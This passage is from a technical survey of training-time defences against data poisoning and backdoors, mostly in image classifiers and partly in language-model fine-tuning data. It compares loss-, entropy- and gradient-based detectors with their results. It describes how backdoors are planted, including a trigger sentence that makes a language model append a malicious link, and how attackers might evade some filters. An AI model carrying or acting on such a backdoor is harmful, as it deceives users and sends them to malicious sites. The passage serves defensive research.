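The first term is the ordinary loss on labelled images. For a suspect image, the method forms a guess from the model's own predictions, and $\ell_u$ measures how far the model's output is from that guess. An image of a truck with a trigger and the label "bird" can still help the model learn to recognise trucks, because the method ignores the false label.

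Training on CIFAR-10 takes 120 epochs. For the first 90, a low loss counts as evidence that an example is *clean*, the reverse of the rule in Anti-Backdoor Learning. This makes sense because the clean pool starts with ten trusted images per class, and a model that has learned its labels from trusted images has not learned the trigger. It classifies a truck with the trigger as a truck, so the loss is high if the label is "bird".

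The clean pool has to grow slowly for this to hold. During the first 60 epochs, the method adds only the ten lowest-loss images per class every five epochs. When Gao and colleagues sped this up, a lot of poison got into the clean pool and the defence failed, especially against WaNet and the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues. From epoch 60 to 90, the clean pool is the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, regardless of class. Taking equal numbers from each class would bring in more poison from the target class, and in a test with 20% BadNets poison that was enough for the backdoor to survive.

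By epoch 90 the model has learned most of the clean data, but its accuracy still lags behind normal training. Some clean images are hard to classify and have a high loss, just like the poison, so they remain in the suspect pool. To get them out, Gao and colleagues return to the speed at which a model learns poison. At each of the last 30 epochs, they copy the model and train the copy for one epoch on the entire dataset, with all the labels. Then they measure how much the loss on each example has dropped:

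$$\Delta(x,y) = \ell(\theta; x,y) - \ell(\theta'; x,y),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model and $\theta'$ for those of the copy.

| Type of example | Loss before | Loss after one epoch | Drop | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clean image | Low | Low | Small | Clean |
| Hard clean image | High | Still high | Small | Clean |
| Poisoned image | High | Near zero | Large | Suspect |

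The half of the dataset with the smallest drop in loss becomes the new clean pool. The copy has now learned the backdoor, so the method discards it and continues with the original model. Gao and colleagues train only some of the copy's layers. When they trained all of them at a low poison rate, the drops for clean and poisoned examples were more similar, and more poisoned examples entered the clean pool.

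On CIFAR-10, the average success rate of six attacks was 1.1% with this method, and accuracy on clean images was 93.3%. Anti-Backdoor Learning reached 2.1% and 88.7%, even though Gao and colleagues gave it the best value of $\gamma$ for each attack. Most of the gain is in accuracy. The accuracy gain was largest for Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection in glass (93.5% against 82.7%), and for WaNet (93.1% against 84.1%). The method also reduced the success rate of an all-to-all attack from 89.6% to 3.6%. A model may not learn such a backdoor faster than the clean task, but the false labels still produce a high loss in a model trained on clean images.

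Adaptive splitting takes about three times as long as Anti-Backdoor Learning, 9,990 seconds against 3,200 on CIFAR-10. It also needs enough trusted images. With one per class instead of ten, the Blend and WaNet attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. The 100 images don't have to come from the same dataset, though. When Gao and colleagues started from 100 ImageNet pictures, none of the four attacks they tried succeeded more than 3.5% of the time.

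### Repeating the isolation

Adaptive splitting works well for training a model but poorly for identifying poisoned examples, because it always treats half the dataset as suspect. In *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023) aim for a precise list of poisoned examples. They use the loss only to choose initial samples. After training with local gradient ascent, they take the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as a poison sample and the 20% with the highest loss as a clean sample. They describe this training as "a few epochs", but in their experiments it lasts 200.

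The next step looks inside the network. Each layer of an image classifier has many channels, and each channel responds to a particular kind of pattern. Some should respond strongly to the trigger. For channel $i$ in layer $l$, Chen and colleagues compute

$$d_i^l = \max_{x\in P_p} f_i^l(x) - \left(\mu_{b,i}^l + 3\,\sigma_{b,i}^l\right).$$

Here $f_i^l(x)$ is the channel's response to image $x$, $P_p$ is the poison sample, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the response over the clean sample. A large $d$ means that at least one suspected image activates the channel far more than clean images normally do. In each layer, the method selects the channels with the largest $d$. It then scores each training image by summing its responses in these channels, and a clustering algorithm divides the scores into a high group and a low group. Images in the high group are suspected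 of being poisoned.

One round of this makes many mistakes. The clean sample consists of the images with the highest loss, which are unlikely to be typical of clean data, so the method may pick channels that also respond to ordinary clean images. The method therefore adds the low group to the clean sample, recomputes the means and standard deviations, chooses new channels and sorts the whole dataset again. The poison sample stays the same. A poisoned image that enters the clean sample never leaves it, but a later round can still flag it.

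Chen and colleagues use eight rounds, though they think five are enough for most attacks. In a test with 20% poison, BadNets still succeeded 99.81% of the time and Blend 98.73% when the final model was trained after one round. After three rounds, both succeeded less than 1% of the time. They present repetition mainly as a way to reduce false positives, and the false positive rate did fall with each round. The drop in attack success suggests that repetition also catches poison that the first round missed.

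They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with seven attacks, with a poison rate of 5% for most and 8% for the two clean-label ones. For adaptive splitting, they counted the whole suspect pool as flagged. The last two columns below show what the average rates would give on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison.

| Method | True positive rate | False positive rate | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
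| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 90.64% | 1.07% | about 510 | 82% |
| Adaptive splitting | 94.74% | 47.70% | about 22,700 | 9% |
| Progressive isolation | 99.95% | 0.06% | about 30 | 99% |

Anti-Backdoor Learning can't find 90% of the poison while isolating only 1% of the data, so Chen and colleagues must have let it isolate a larger share here. It still missed almost a tenth of the poison, which is more than 200 images at this poison rate.

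Progressive isolation can work even when most of its poison sample is clean. Chen and colleagues replaced up to 80% of the sample with randomly chosen clean images, and the true positive rate stayed above 99.6% in all five attacks they tried, with a false positive rate of at most 0.62%. Clean images selected by mistake could do more harm than random ones, because images with an unusually low loss may share a feature that the method mistakes for a trigger. The method would fail if the sample contained no poison. That could happen at poison rates well below 5%, the lowest they tested, if the loss on the poison no longer falls first.

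Chen and colleagues also assume the defender knows that the dataset contains poison. The clustering step always produces two groups, so the method would flag some images even in a clean dataset.

### Keeping only the examples that stay uncertain

A defender who mainly wants a clean model can settle for less than a complete list of the poison. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, keep a little over half of the training data, choosing the examples about which the model stays uncertain for longest. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities and average it over $T$ epochs:

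$$\text{CENT}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{norm}\!\left(-\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k\right).$$

The normalisation rescales each epoch's values to the range 0 to 1. Entropy doesn't depend on the given label. It is low whenever the model is confident, and models quickly become confident about poison. Measurements from a single epoch were unreliable and often missed a large amount of poison, and the gap between clean and poisoned examples shrank towards the end of training. Averaging over 40 epochs preserves the early difference. The method also trains on softened labels for the uncertain examples in each epoch, which keeps the model unsure about them and widens the gap.

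When 5% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, the selected data contained no BadNets or Blend poison. The worst case was an adaptive version of Blend, which left about 150 poisoned images among the 28,000 selected and succeeded 5.7% of the time. The average success rate across eight attacks was 1.8%, compared with 25.6% for Anti-Backdoor Learning in the same tests. Leaving out nearly half the data barely changed accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, which was 94.8%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training.

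## Gradient size and direction as evidence of poison

Loss and entropy each give one number per example per epoch, while an example's gradient has both a size and a direction. Two findings about gradient size seem to conflict, but they can both be true because they apply to different moments in training. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) report in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* that poisoned examples have larger gradients than clean ones. Li and colleagues found that models learn poison quickly, and examples a model has already learned have small gradients, so poisoned examples should soon have small gradients.

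### The gradient in the last layer

Let $h$ be the network's internal description of an input just before the final layer, and let $W$ be that layer's weights. The class scores are $z = Wh$, so the derivative of the score $z_k$ with respect to row $k$ of $W$ is $h$, and the other rows have no effect on it. Putting this into the formula that Paul and colleagues use for the per-example gradient gives

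$$\nabla_W\,\ell = (p-y)\,h^{\top}.$$

The entry in row $k$ and column $j$ is $(p_k-y_k)\,h_j$. Squaring all the entries and adding them up gives

$$\|\nabla_W\,\ell\|^2 = \sum_k\sum_j (p_k-y_k)^2\,h_j^2 = \|p-y\|^2\,\|h\|^2,$$

so the length of the gradient is $\|p-y\|\cdot\|h\|$, the size of the error times the size of the internal description.

Take a truck with a trigger and the label "bird", in a ten-class model:

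| What the model has learned | Its prediction | $\lVert p-y\rVert$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% for every class | 0.95 |
| Trucks, but not the trigger | 99% truck | 1.41 |
| The trigger | 99% bird | 0.01 |

If $\|h\|$ stays about the same, the gradient shrinks more than a hundredfold once the model learns the trigger. A defender will therefore find that poison has large gradients before that point and small ones afterwards. With a strong trigger and plenty of poison, the period of large gradients may be very short. In the small two-class model described earlier, the poison had no such period at a poison rate of 5%, while at 0.2% its loss doubled before it fell.

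The size of the error also gives a defender little information beyond the loss. If the model gives the label a probability of $q$, then $\|p-y\|$ lies between $(1-q)\sqrt{1+1/(K-1)}$ and $(1-q)\sqrt{2}$, depending on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. With ten classes, the upper limit is only about a third higher than the lower one.

The other layers can add information, but the length of the full gradient is a crude summary of them. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, measured gradients for triggered test images in a two-class version of CIFAR-10. The first and last layers held 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, and which of the two contributed more depended on the trigger. In a speech dataset with a backdoor, they found clean recordings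 with much larger gradients than any poisoned one. The direction of the gradient is therefore a more promising signal than its length.

### Measurements on FashionMNIST

Hong and colleagues compared two kinds of poison on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The first kind contradicts the clean data, and the second adds a feature for the model to learn. To make the first kind, they laid a picture of a coat over a picture of a dress, labelled the result "dress", and varied how strongly the coat showed. To make the second, they put a white square in the top-left corner of some pictures and labelled them "coat". The squares ranged from 1×1 pixel to 14×14 pixels, a quarter of the picture.

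During each epoch, they computed the average gradient of the poisoned examples and the average gradient of the clean ones. They compared the lengths of the two averages and used cosine similarity to compare their directions. Cosine similarity is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

| Model | Poison | Length, poison relative to clean | Cosine similarity |
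|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, trained from scratch on 10,800 dresses and coats | 100 mixed pictures | High throughout | Below 0 |
| Small neural network, already trained on clean data and then retrained | The same 100 pictures | Higher still | Below 0, nearing −1 for the strongest mixtures |
| The same network | 1% of pictures with a square | High at first, near 0 at the end | Near 0 at the end |

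The mixed pictures keep their large gradients because the model keeps learning the opposite from the clean dresses and coats. The pictures with a square are backdoor examples. By the end of training, their average gradient is much shorter than the clean pictures', as the last-layer formula predicts. So for backdoors, the finding that poison has larger gradients holds only early in training.

The experiment's setup also made detection easier. The retrained network had already learned the clean data, so the clean gradients were small from the start. Hong and colleagues also compared average gradients, and averaging partly cancels the gradients of varied clean pictures while those of pictures with the same square add up. A filter for individual examples would need a typical poisoned picture to have a larger gradient than a typical clean one, which may not have been the case here.

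### Limiting gradients instead of removing examples

Hong and colleagues propose gradient shaping instead of such a filter. It leaves the data alone and reduces the differences between gradients during training. They argue that poison can work even when it closely resembles clean data, so every filter has to assume something about the attack, and a later attack can be designed to break that assumption. Many filters are also slow because they have to analyse the training set repeatedly.

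To test the idea, they used DP-SGD, a training method developed to protect the privacy of the people in a dataset. It shortens every per-example gradient that is longer than a limit $C$ and then adds random noise $\xi_t$ to the sum:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{M}\left(\sum_{(x,y)\in S_t} g_t(x,y)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_t(x,y)\|}\right) + \xi_t\right), \qquad \xi_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I).$$

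Limiting gradient size worked fairly well against the targeted attack of Shafahi and colleagues when the attacker used a single poisoned example. With a linear classifier trained on shopping records, a limit of 0.1 lowered the attack success rate from 47% to 9%, and the model lost less than 10% of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the same limit lowered the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. A version with added noise gave about the same protection and reduced that loss to 15%.

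When the attacker could use several poisoned examples, shortening the gradients to a limit was no longer enough to stop the attack. On the shopping records, the attack still succeeded more than 94% of the time at every limit tested, although it needed an average of 5.4 poisoned examples at the strictest limit, compared with 1.1 at the loosest. The limit applies to each gradient separately, so a few short gradients in the same direction can change the model as much as one long gradient. Adding a lot of noise lowered the success rate to 7%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy by three quarters.

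DP-SGD failed against a strong attack by Steinhardt and others, which tries to reduce a linear classifier's overall accuracy. With 4,320 poisoned examples added to 10,800 clean ones, the attack reduced accuracy by 18% without a defence and by 22% when DP-SGD limited each example's gradient norm to 2. Hong and colleagues found that the poison consisted of 3,970 copies of a single coat and 350 copies of two dresses, and they consider the attack unrealistic. But a backdoor also relies on many examples that push the model in the same direction, and they did not test DP-SGD against backdoors.

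### Poison with isolated gradients

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, do remove examples, and they choose them by how unusual their gradients are. They mainly consider targeted clean-label attacks. For such an attack to succeed, training on the poison must change the weights in roughly the same way as training on the chosen test image $x_t$, called the target, with the attacker's label $y_{\text{adv}}$ would:

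$$\nabla \ell(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}) \approx \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\nabla\ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

Here $P$ is the set of poisoned images and $\delta_i$ is the small change the attacker makes to image $i$. In most of Yang and colleagues' tests, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, and for many images this isn't enough to produce the right gradient. They took 500 images poisoned by Gradient Matching, an attack that aligns the gradients directly, and found that the smallest subset that made the attack succeed contained only 8% of them. In transfer learning, where only the last layer is trained, about 90% of the poisoned images were effective, because the attacker has a much smaller gradient to match.

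During training, the gradients of the effective poison became more similar to the gradient of the target but remained very different from one another. Vectors with millions of entries can easily do both. If each of 40 gradients has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the target's gradient, and they have nothing else in common, any two of them have a similarity of only 0.09, but their average has a similarity of 0.89 with the target's gradient. Each poisoned image looks like an outlier in its class, but together they push the model toward the result the attacker wants.

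Loss and confidence don't identify the effective poison images, which lay well inside a class at some epochs and near the boundary between classes at others. When Yang and colleagues dropped the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, they removed many clean images and missed much of the effective poison.

Their method, EPIC, works as follows:

1. Train normally for 10 to 30 epochs.
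2. In each class, choose a set $S$ of representative examples, called medoids, that minimises the total distance $\sum_i \min_{j\in S}\|g_i-g_j\|$ from every gradient to that of the nearest medoid. The medoids make up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. Finding the best set is intractable, so a greedy algorithm adds whichever example helps most.
3. Assign every example to its nearest medoid, and drop each medoid that has no other example assigned to it.
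4. Train on the remaining data for a few epochs, then repeat from step 2.

To save time, EPIC uses $W^{\top}(p-y)$, the gradient with respect to the last layer's input. All examples in a class have the same label, so the distance between two of their gradients depends only on the model's predicted probabilities. Examples that the model has learned well have gradients close to zero, so they form a large cluster. Poison would join this cluster once the model learned it, so EPIC has to find it earlier.

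In the table below, "transfer" means training only the last layer, and "fine-tuning" means further training all layers of a previously trained model. Feature Collision is Shafahi and colleagues' attack, Bullseye Polytope is a stronger attack of the same kind, and Sleeper Agent is a clean-label backdoor whose poisoned images don't show the trigger.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Training | Success, no defence | Success, EPIC | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, EPIC |
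|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Matching | From scratch | 45% | 1% | 95.0% | 90.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | From scratch | 78.5% | 11.6% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer | 86% | 1% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Feature Collision | Transfer | 40% | 0% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning | 80% | 0% | 92.2% | 92.4% |

EPIC's main drawback is that it lowers accuracy when training from scratch, by an amount that depends on the number of medoids. With 10% medoids, the Gradient Matching attack succeeded 2.3% of the time and accuracy was 92.5%. With 30%, the attack succeeded 0.7% of the time and accuracy was 87.1%. DP-SGD reduced the success rate to 2%, but its accuracy was only 80.7%. Spectral Signatures kept accuracy at 93.0%, but the attack succeeded 10% of the time. EPIC took 88 to 110 minutes for 200 epochs, compared with 78 for ordinary training.

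These results provide little evidence about dirty-label backdoors, which Yang and colleagues did not include in their main tests. They note that an attacker could get past EPIC by making the effective poisons form clusters, but they expect this to be difficult in a targeted attack. An ordinary patch trigger would probably produce such clusters without extra effort from the attacker, because hundreds of images with the same patch and label are likely to have similar gradients.

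### Influence added up over training

A different use of gradient direction starts from a suspicious prediction and works back to the training examples behind it. If the model takes a training step on the example $z$ alone, its weights change by $-\eta\,g_t(z)$. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on a test example $z'$ by $\eta\,g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z')$. Adding this up over a set $\mathcal{T}$ of saved checkpoints gives a score known as TracInCP:

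$$I(z,z') = \sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \frac{\eta_t}{M}\; g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z').$$

The label of $z'$ is the trained model's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. If the model classifies an image of a truck with a trigger as "bird", the training examples with the highest scores should be the ones that caused this prediction.

In practice the score often misses them. In the last layer, the dot product is

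$$g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z') = \big[(p-y)\cdot(p'-y')\big]\,\big[h\cdot h'\big],$$

which is close to zero whenever the model has already learned $z$. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. For models with a single output and a common loss such as two-class cross-entropy, they prove that a lower loss always means a smaller gradient with respect to the output. With more classes, there are some exceptions.

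One experiment tested influence methods on a task designed to be unrealistically easy. The clean data was 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes from CIFAR-10, and the poison was 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". A model trained on all of this called every new handwritten zero an airplane, while a model trained only on the photographs did so about half the time, so the 150 zeros were clearly responsible. Yet none of four established influence methods, including TracInCP, consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential training examples. The typical loss on the zeros was usually several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs, so their gradients were tiny.

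Hammoudeh and Lowd fix this by dividing each gradient by its length, so that only the direction counts:

$$\text{GAS}(z,z') = \sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \frac{\eta_t}{M}\;\frac{g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z')}{\|g_t(z)\|\,\|g_t(z')\|}.$$

GAS stands for gradient aggregated similarity. Suppose at some checkpoint a poisoned example has a gradient of length 0.01 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the test example, while a difficult clean example has a gradient of length 1 and a similarity of 0.1. If the test gradient has length 1, the dot products are 0.009 and 0.1, so the clean example appears far more influential. Dividing each dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives scores of 0.9 and 0.1. With this division, the highest-ranked examples in the test with the handwritten zeros were consistently zeros.

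GAS starts from a prediction, but a defender usually doesn't know which predictions the attacker has manipulated, so Hammoudeh and Lowd compute the scores for many test inputs. An ordinary prediction depends weakly on many training examples, while a manipulated one has an unusual group of very influential examples. Their procedure measures how far the highest scores are from the median and ranks the test inputs by this distance. It then removes the training examples with extreme scores for the most suspicious input, retrains the model, and repeats this until the model's prediction for that input changes.

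| Attack | Share of poison removed | Share of clean data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in speech: a burst of noise raises a spoken digit by one | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Backdoor in images: one pixel, four pixels or faint noise | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Targeted poison in film reviews | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Targeted clean-label poison in images | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The image backdoor used 150 poisoned examples in a training set of 10,000. At the rates in the table, the procedure removes about 131 poisoned images and 49 clean ones, for a precision of 73%. These rates assume that the defender starts from a genuine target. The procedure stops only when the attack fails on that target, so the effect on other triggered inputs is better evidence that it works. Using only one target in each case, it reduced the success rate on those inputs from 100% to 4.7% for the speech backdoor and from 90.5% to 11.9% for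 the image backdoor.

Hammoudeh and Lowd expect their method to miss attacks with very few poisoned examples, but also attacks that poison around 10% of the data, because the influential examples are then too common to stand out. Isolating low-loss examples, by contrast, works best when there is a lot of poison. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method also requires a triggered input among the test inputs, so it can't be used to clean a dataset before anyone has used the trigger.

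### The cost of tracking every example

The score also requires the gradient of every training example at every saved checkpoint. *f-INE* (2025), which estimates influence in a poisoned language model, uses 100 checkpoints spread evenly over training and compresses each gradient to a few thousand numbers. Using only 60 or 80 checkpoints made the scores less useful, while stronger compression made them only slightly worse. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, storing 8,192 numbers per gradient at 100 checkpoints would take about 164 gigabytes. Storing the full gradients of a ResNet-18 would take more than ten times as much space for a single checkpoint.

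*PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) also follows individual examples through training to find clean-label backdoors. It borrows from taint tracking, a software security technique that marks untrusted data and follows it through a running program. PoisonSpot records how each example affects the weight updates over time, traces signs of poisoning back to particular examples, and flags the high-risk ones.

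*Poison Forensics* (2021) clusters the training examples by their effect on the model's weights, then discards benign clusters until only the poison is left. It reports a precision above 98.4% and a true positive rate above 96.8%. Working with groups makes sense because removing any single poisoned example usually leaves the backdoor intact. *TraceGuard* (2026) provides some support for this in tests on multimodal data. It identifies examples whose joint removal disrupts an attack, even though not all the features it uses to select them reproduce the ranking by individual influence.

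### Gradients from one trained model

Computing gradients only once, after training, takes less compute. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) does this for a model that summarises text. It estimates each training example's influence on 1,000 clean documents and passes the 20% with the largest scores, positive or negative, to a second filter based on their meaning. The first step assumes that poison has an unusually strong influence, which is risky at the end of training, when the model may have a very low loss on the poison. In the experiment with handwritten zeros, methods that used only the finished model did up to ten times worse than those that used checkpoints. Dividing by the length of the gradient improved these methods too.

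Some methods use gradients with respect to the input instead of the weights. The input gradient shows how much the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly:

$$\nabla_x\,\ell = \sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\nabla_x z_k .$$

If a model depends on a small patch, the patch's pixels should stand out. Consistent with this, the maps in *FLARE* highlighted small regions around a BadNets trigger. A trigger spread over the whole picture has no small region to highlight. The formula for the input gradient also contains the error $p-y$, so the gradient becomes small once the model has learned the example, although its pattern may still be visible after rescaling.

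*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) uses input gradients during training to study how models memorise poison. It adds the penalty $\kappa\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|^2$ to the loss to make the model less sensitive to small changes in the input. Hong and colleagues point out that such penalties require a lot of computation, because each training step has to differentiate through a gradient.

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, avoid the vanishing error term by differentiating the score of the labelled class instead of the loss. Their detector, AGPD, is the example that Wu and colleagues give in *BackdoorBench* of finding poison through activation gradients. For layer $l$, with activations $a^{(l)}$ at $H\times V$ positions in the image, AGPD computes

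$$g^{(l)}(x,y) = \frac{1}{HV}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial a^{(l)}_{:,i,j}} .$$

This gives one number per channel, and it can remain large even when the loss is almost zero. It would be useless at the input of the final linear layer, where the derivative of $z_y$ is row $y$ of $W$, which is the same for every image with that label. In earlier layers, the derivative depends on how the network computes the score. The network classifies both a clean bird and a truck with a trigger as "bird", but for different reasons, so their gradients should point in different directions.

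AGPD needs at least one trusted image from each class as a reference. It measures the angle between the reference image's gradient and that of every other image in the class. It then takes the image with the largest angle as a second reference and calculates how widely the gradients are spread between the two. A class that contains both clean and poisoned images should have an unusually large spread. AGPD compares the classes in every layer, uses the layer where one class stands out most, and treats a class as a target class if its spread is far enough above the median.

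Within that class, it scores each image by its position between the two references. If $\theta_0$ is the angle to the trusted image and $\theta_*$ the angle to the most distant one, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1-\cos\theta_*}{(1-\cos\theta_*)+(1-\cos\theta_0)} .$$

A score near 1 means the image is close to the trusted one. AGPD removes the images that score below 0.05, recalculates the angles for the rest and repeats until no images are left. It then goes back and chooses as its stopping point a round after which the distribution of scores had become stable.

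Yuan and colleagues compared AGPD with eight other detectors on ten attacks, using ten trusted images per class, and report that AGPD detected poison better. They poisoned 10% of the data in the dirty-label attacks and 5% in the clean-label ones. At 10%, half of the CIFAR-10 images labelled with the target class are poisoned, which makes the spread easy to notice. If only 50 images were poisoned, the most distant image could still be one of them, but they would have much less effect on the average spread of a class with 5,000 clean images. An all-to-all attack also makes classes harder to compare, because every class contains poison and the median no longer shows what a clean class looks like.

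## Gradient tests for language-model fine-tuning data

The detectors described so far mostly protect classifiers, whereas language models write free text. Developers adapt language models to a task by fine-tuning, which means training them further on example prompts with the desired answers. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning these examples. In one test attack, the question "where is electrolux based?" is followed by an irrelevant trigger sentence, "I watch this 3D movie". The answer is still "Stockholm", but the attacker has added an invitation to click a malicious link for more information.

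Language-model fine-tuning data has no target class. AGPD looks for a class with an unusually wide spread of gradients, and EPIC looks for outliers within each class, but in a question-answering dataset nearly every answer may be different. Fine-tuning is also short, lasting three epochs in most of the experiments below, so a defender has little time to watch losses fall.

The gradients are also very large. A language model's output layer gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. In Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, this layer has 32,000 rows (one per token) and 4,096 columns. One example's gradient in this layer alone has 131 million entries, and the gradients of 5,000 examples would fill about 2.6 terabytes.

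### GraCeFul

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, start from the idea that a backdoor is a simpler, lower-frequency mapping than the real task. They expected this difference to show up in the gradients. Their detector, GraCeFul, runs before fine-tuning begins:

1. Compute the output-layer gradient of each example separately.
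2. Apply a two-dimensional cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient as a sum of cosine waves. Keep only the slowest eighth of the waves in each direction, which leaves 1/64 of the numbers.
3. Reduce these to 32 numbers per example with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the examples differ most.
4. Divide the examples into two clusters according to the angles between them, and discard the smaller cluster.

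Running the test before fine-tuning avoids the problem of vanishing gradients, because the model hasn't learned the trigger yet.

The cosine transform's contribution is less clear. In its standard form, it leaves distances and angles between gradients unchanged, so it can't separate clean and poisoned examples by itself. It only affects which 1/64 of the information the method keeps. Wu and colleagues tried other layers and clustering algorithms, but kept the transform throughout. A simpler explanation for the clusters is that all the poisoned answers end with the same words. These words produce similar gradients in the output layer every time, while the clean answers have little in common.

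The tests used four question-answering datasets with up to 5,000 training examples each and a poison rate of 10%. On Llama-2-7B, GraCeFul found at least 98.4% of the poisoned examples in three of the datasets and 87% to 89% in the fourth, WebQA. The attack success rate after fine-tuning was 0% in all twelve combinations of dataset and trigger. Filtering one dataset took 40 minutes, compared with 252 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. When the gradients came from the first attention layer instead, the attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time.

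The last step assumes that less than half of the data is poisoned. Like progressive isolation, it discards some data even when none is poisoned.

### GradSentry

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each example separately instead of clustering. It also uses the output-layer gradient before fine-tuning, but without the cosine transform. To save time, it keeps only the first eighth of the gradient's rows and columns.

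The score comes from the singular values of this smaller matrix. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which is a single column multiplied by a single row. The singular value decomposition chooses these pieces so that they are at right angles to one another, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are their sizes. GradSentry takes the 16 largest, divides each by their sum, and computes the normalised entropy:

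$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{16}\sigma_l}, \qquad \bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j\log p_j .$$

Suppose the largest singular value is 85 and the other fifteen are 1 each. Then $p_1$ is 0.85 and the others are 0.01. The sum is $0.85\times0.163 + 15\times0.01\times4.605 = 0.829$, and dividing by $\log 16 = 2.773$ gives an entropy of 0.30. If all sixteen values are equal, the entropy is 1. Doubling the gradient doubles every singular value but leaves the score unchanged, so the score measures only how the gradient is spread over different directions.

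GradSentry treats high entropy as a sign of poison. It fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores and sets the threshold at the lowest point between the peaks nearest to 0 and 1. If there aren't two clear peaks, it uses 0.7. Zhao and colleagues argue that clean examples mostly reinforce what the model already knows, while a poisoned example has to preserve the normal answer and also teach the trigger, which spreads its gradient over more directions.

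GradSentry was tested on Llama-2-7B with the same four datasets, 10% poison, and four triggers: a set of rare words, a sentence, words placed in two different parts of the prompt, and a rewriting of the text in the style of the Bible. It found 100% of the poison in all sixteen combinations of dataset and trigger, and the attack success rate after filtering was always 0%.

The paper reports recall, which is another name for the true positive rate, and the F1 score, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$. Precision follows from the two:

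$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R-F_1}.$$

For the rare-word trigger (BadNets), this gives the following results. CUBE is an older method that clusters a model's internal representations.

| Dataset | GradSentry, recall / precision | GraCeFul, recall / precision | CUBE, recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% / 56% | 88.5% / 100% | 100% / 35% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% / 99.6% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 25% |
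| CoQA | 100% / 99.2% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 20% |
| NQ | 100% / 95% | 99.4% / 100% | 100% / 55% |

WebQA has 3,401 training examples, so about 340 of them were poisoned. GradSentry flagged all of these along with roughly 270 clean examples. GraCeFul flagged no clean examples but missed about 39 poisoned ones, though the attack still failed after fine-tuning.

If GradSentry flagged the same share of clean WebQA examples when only 1% of the dataset was poisoned, about a tenth of the flagged examples would be poisoned. Its recall, averaged over all datasets and attacks, was 100% at every poison rate from 1% to 90%. GraCeFul fails when most of the data is poisoned, because it treats the smaller cluster as the poisoned one.

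When the data contained no poison, GradSentry kept at least 99.4% of the examples in each of three datasets and 89% of those in WebQA. GraCeFul kept only 52% of WebQA and 78% of CoQA.

Zhao and colleagues trained only small added matrices in their main experiments (a technique called LoRA), but they also report results for fine-tuning all the model's weights. Recall and F1 are identical in the two sets of results, as one would expect from a filter that runs before training, so the full fine-tuning figures are not an independent test of the detector.

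### Whether the entropy measures poison or answer length

The appendix to *GradSentry* contains a formula that suggests a different explanation for these results. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the output-layer gradient is

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^{\top},$$

where $h_t$ is the model's internal description at position $t$, $p_t$ is its prediction for the next token, and $e_{y_t}$ is a list of zeros with a 1 for the correct token. This is the last-layer formula for a classifier, added up over the tokens. Each term has rank one, so the sum has at most $T$ singular values above zero. The entropy is highest when these are all equal, and therefore

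$$\bar H \le \frac{\log T}{\log 16} \qquad \text{for } T \le 16 .$$

| Tokens in the answer | Highest possible entropy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.79 |
| 16 or more | 1 |

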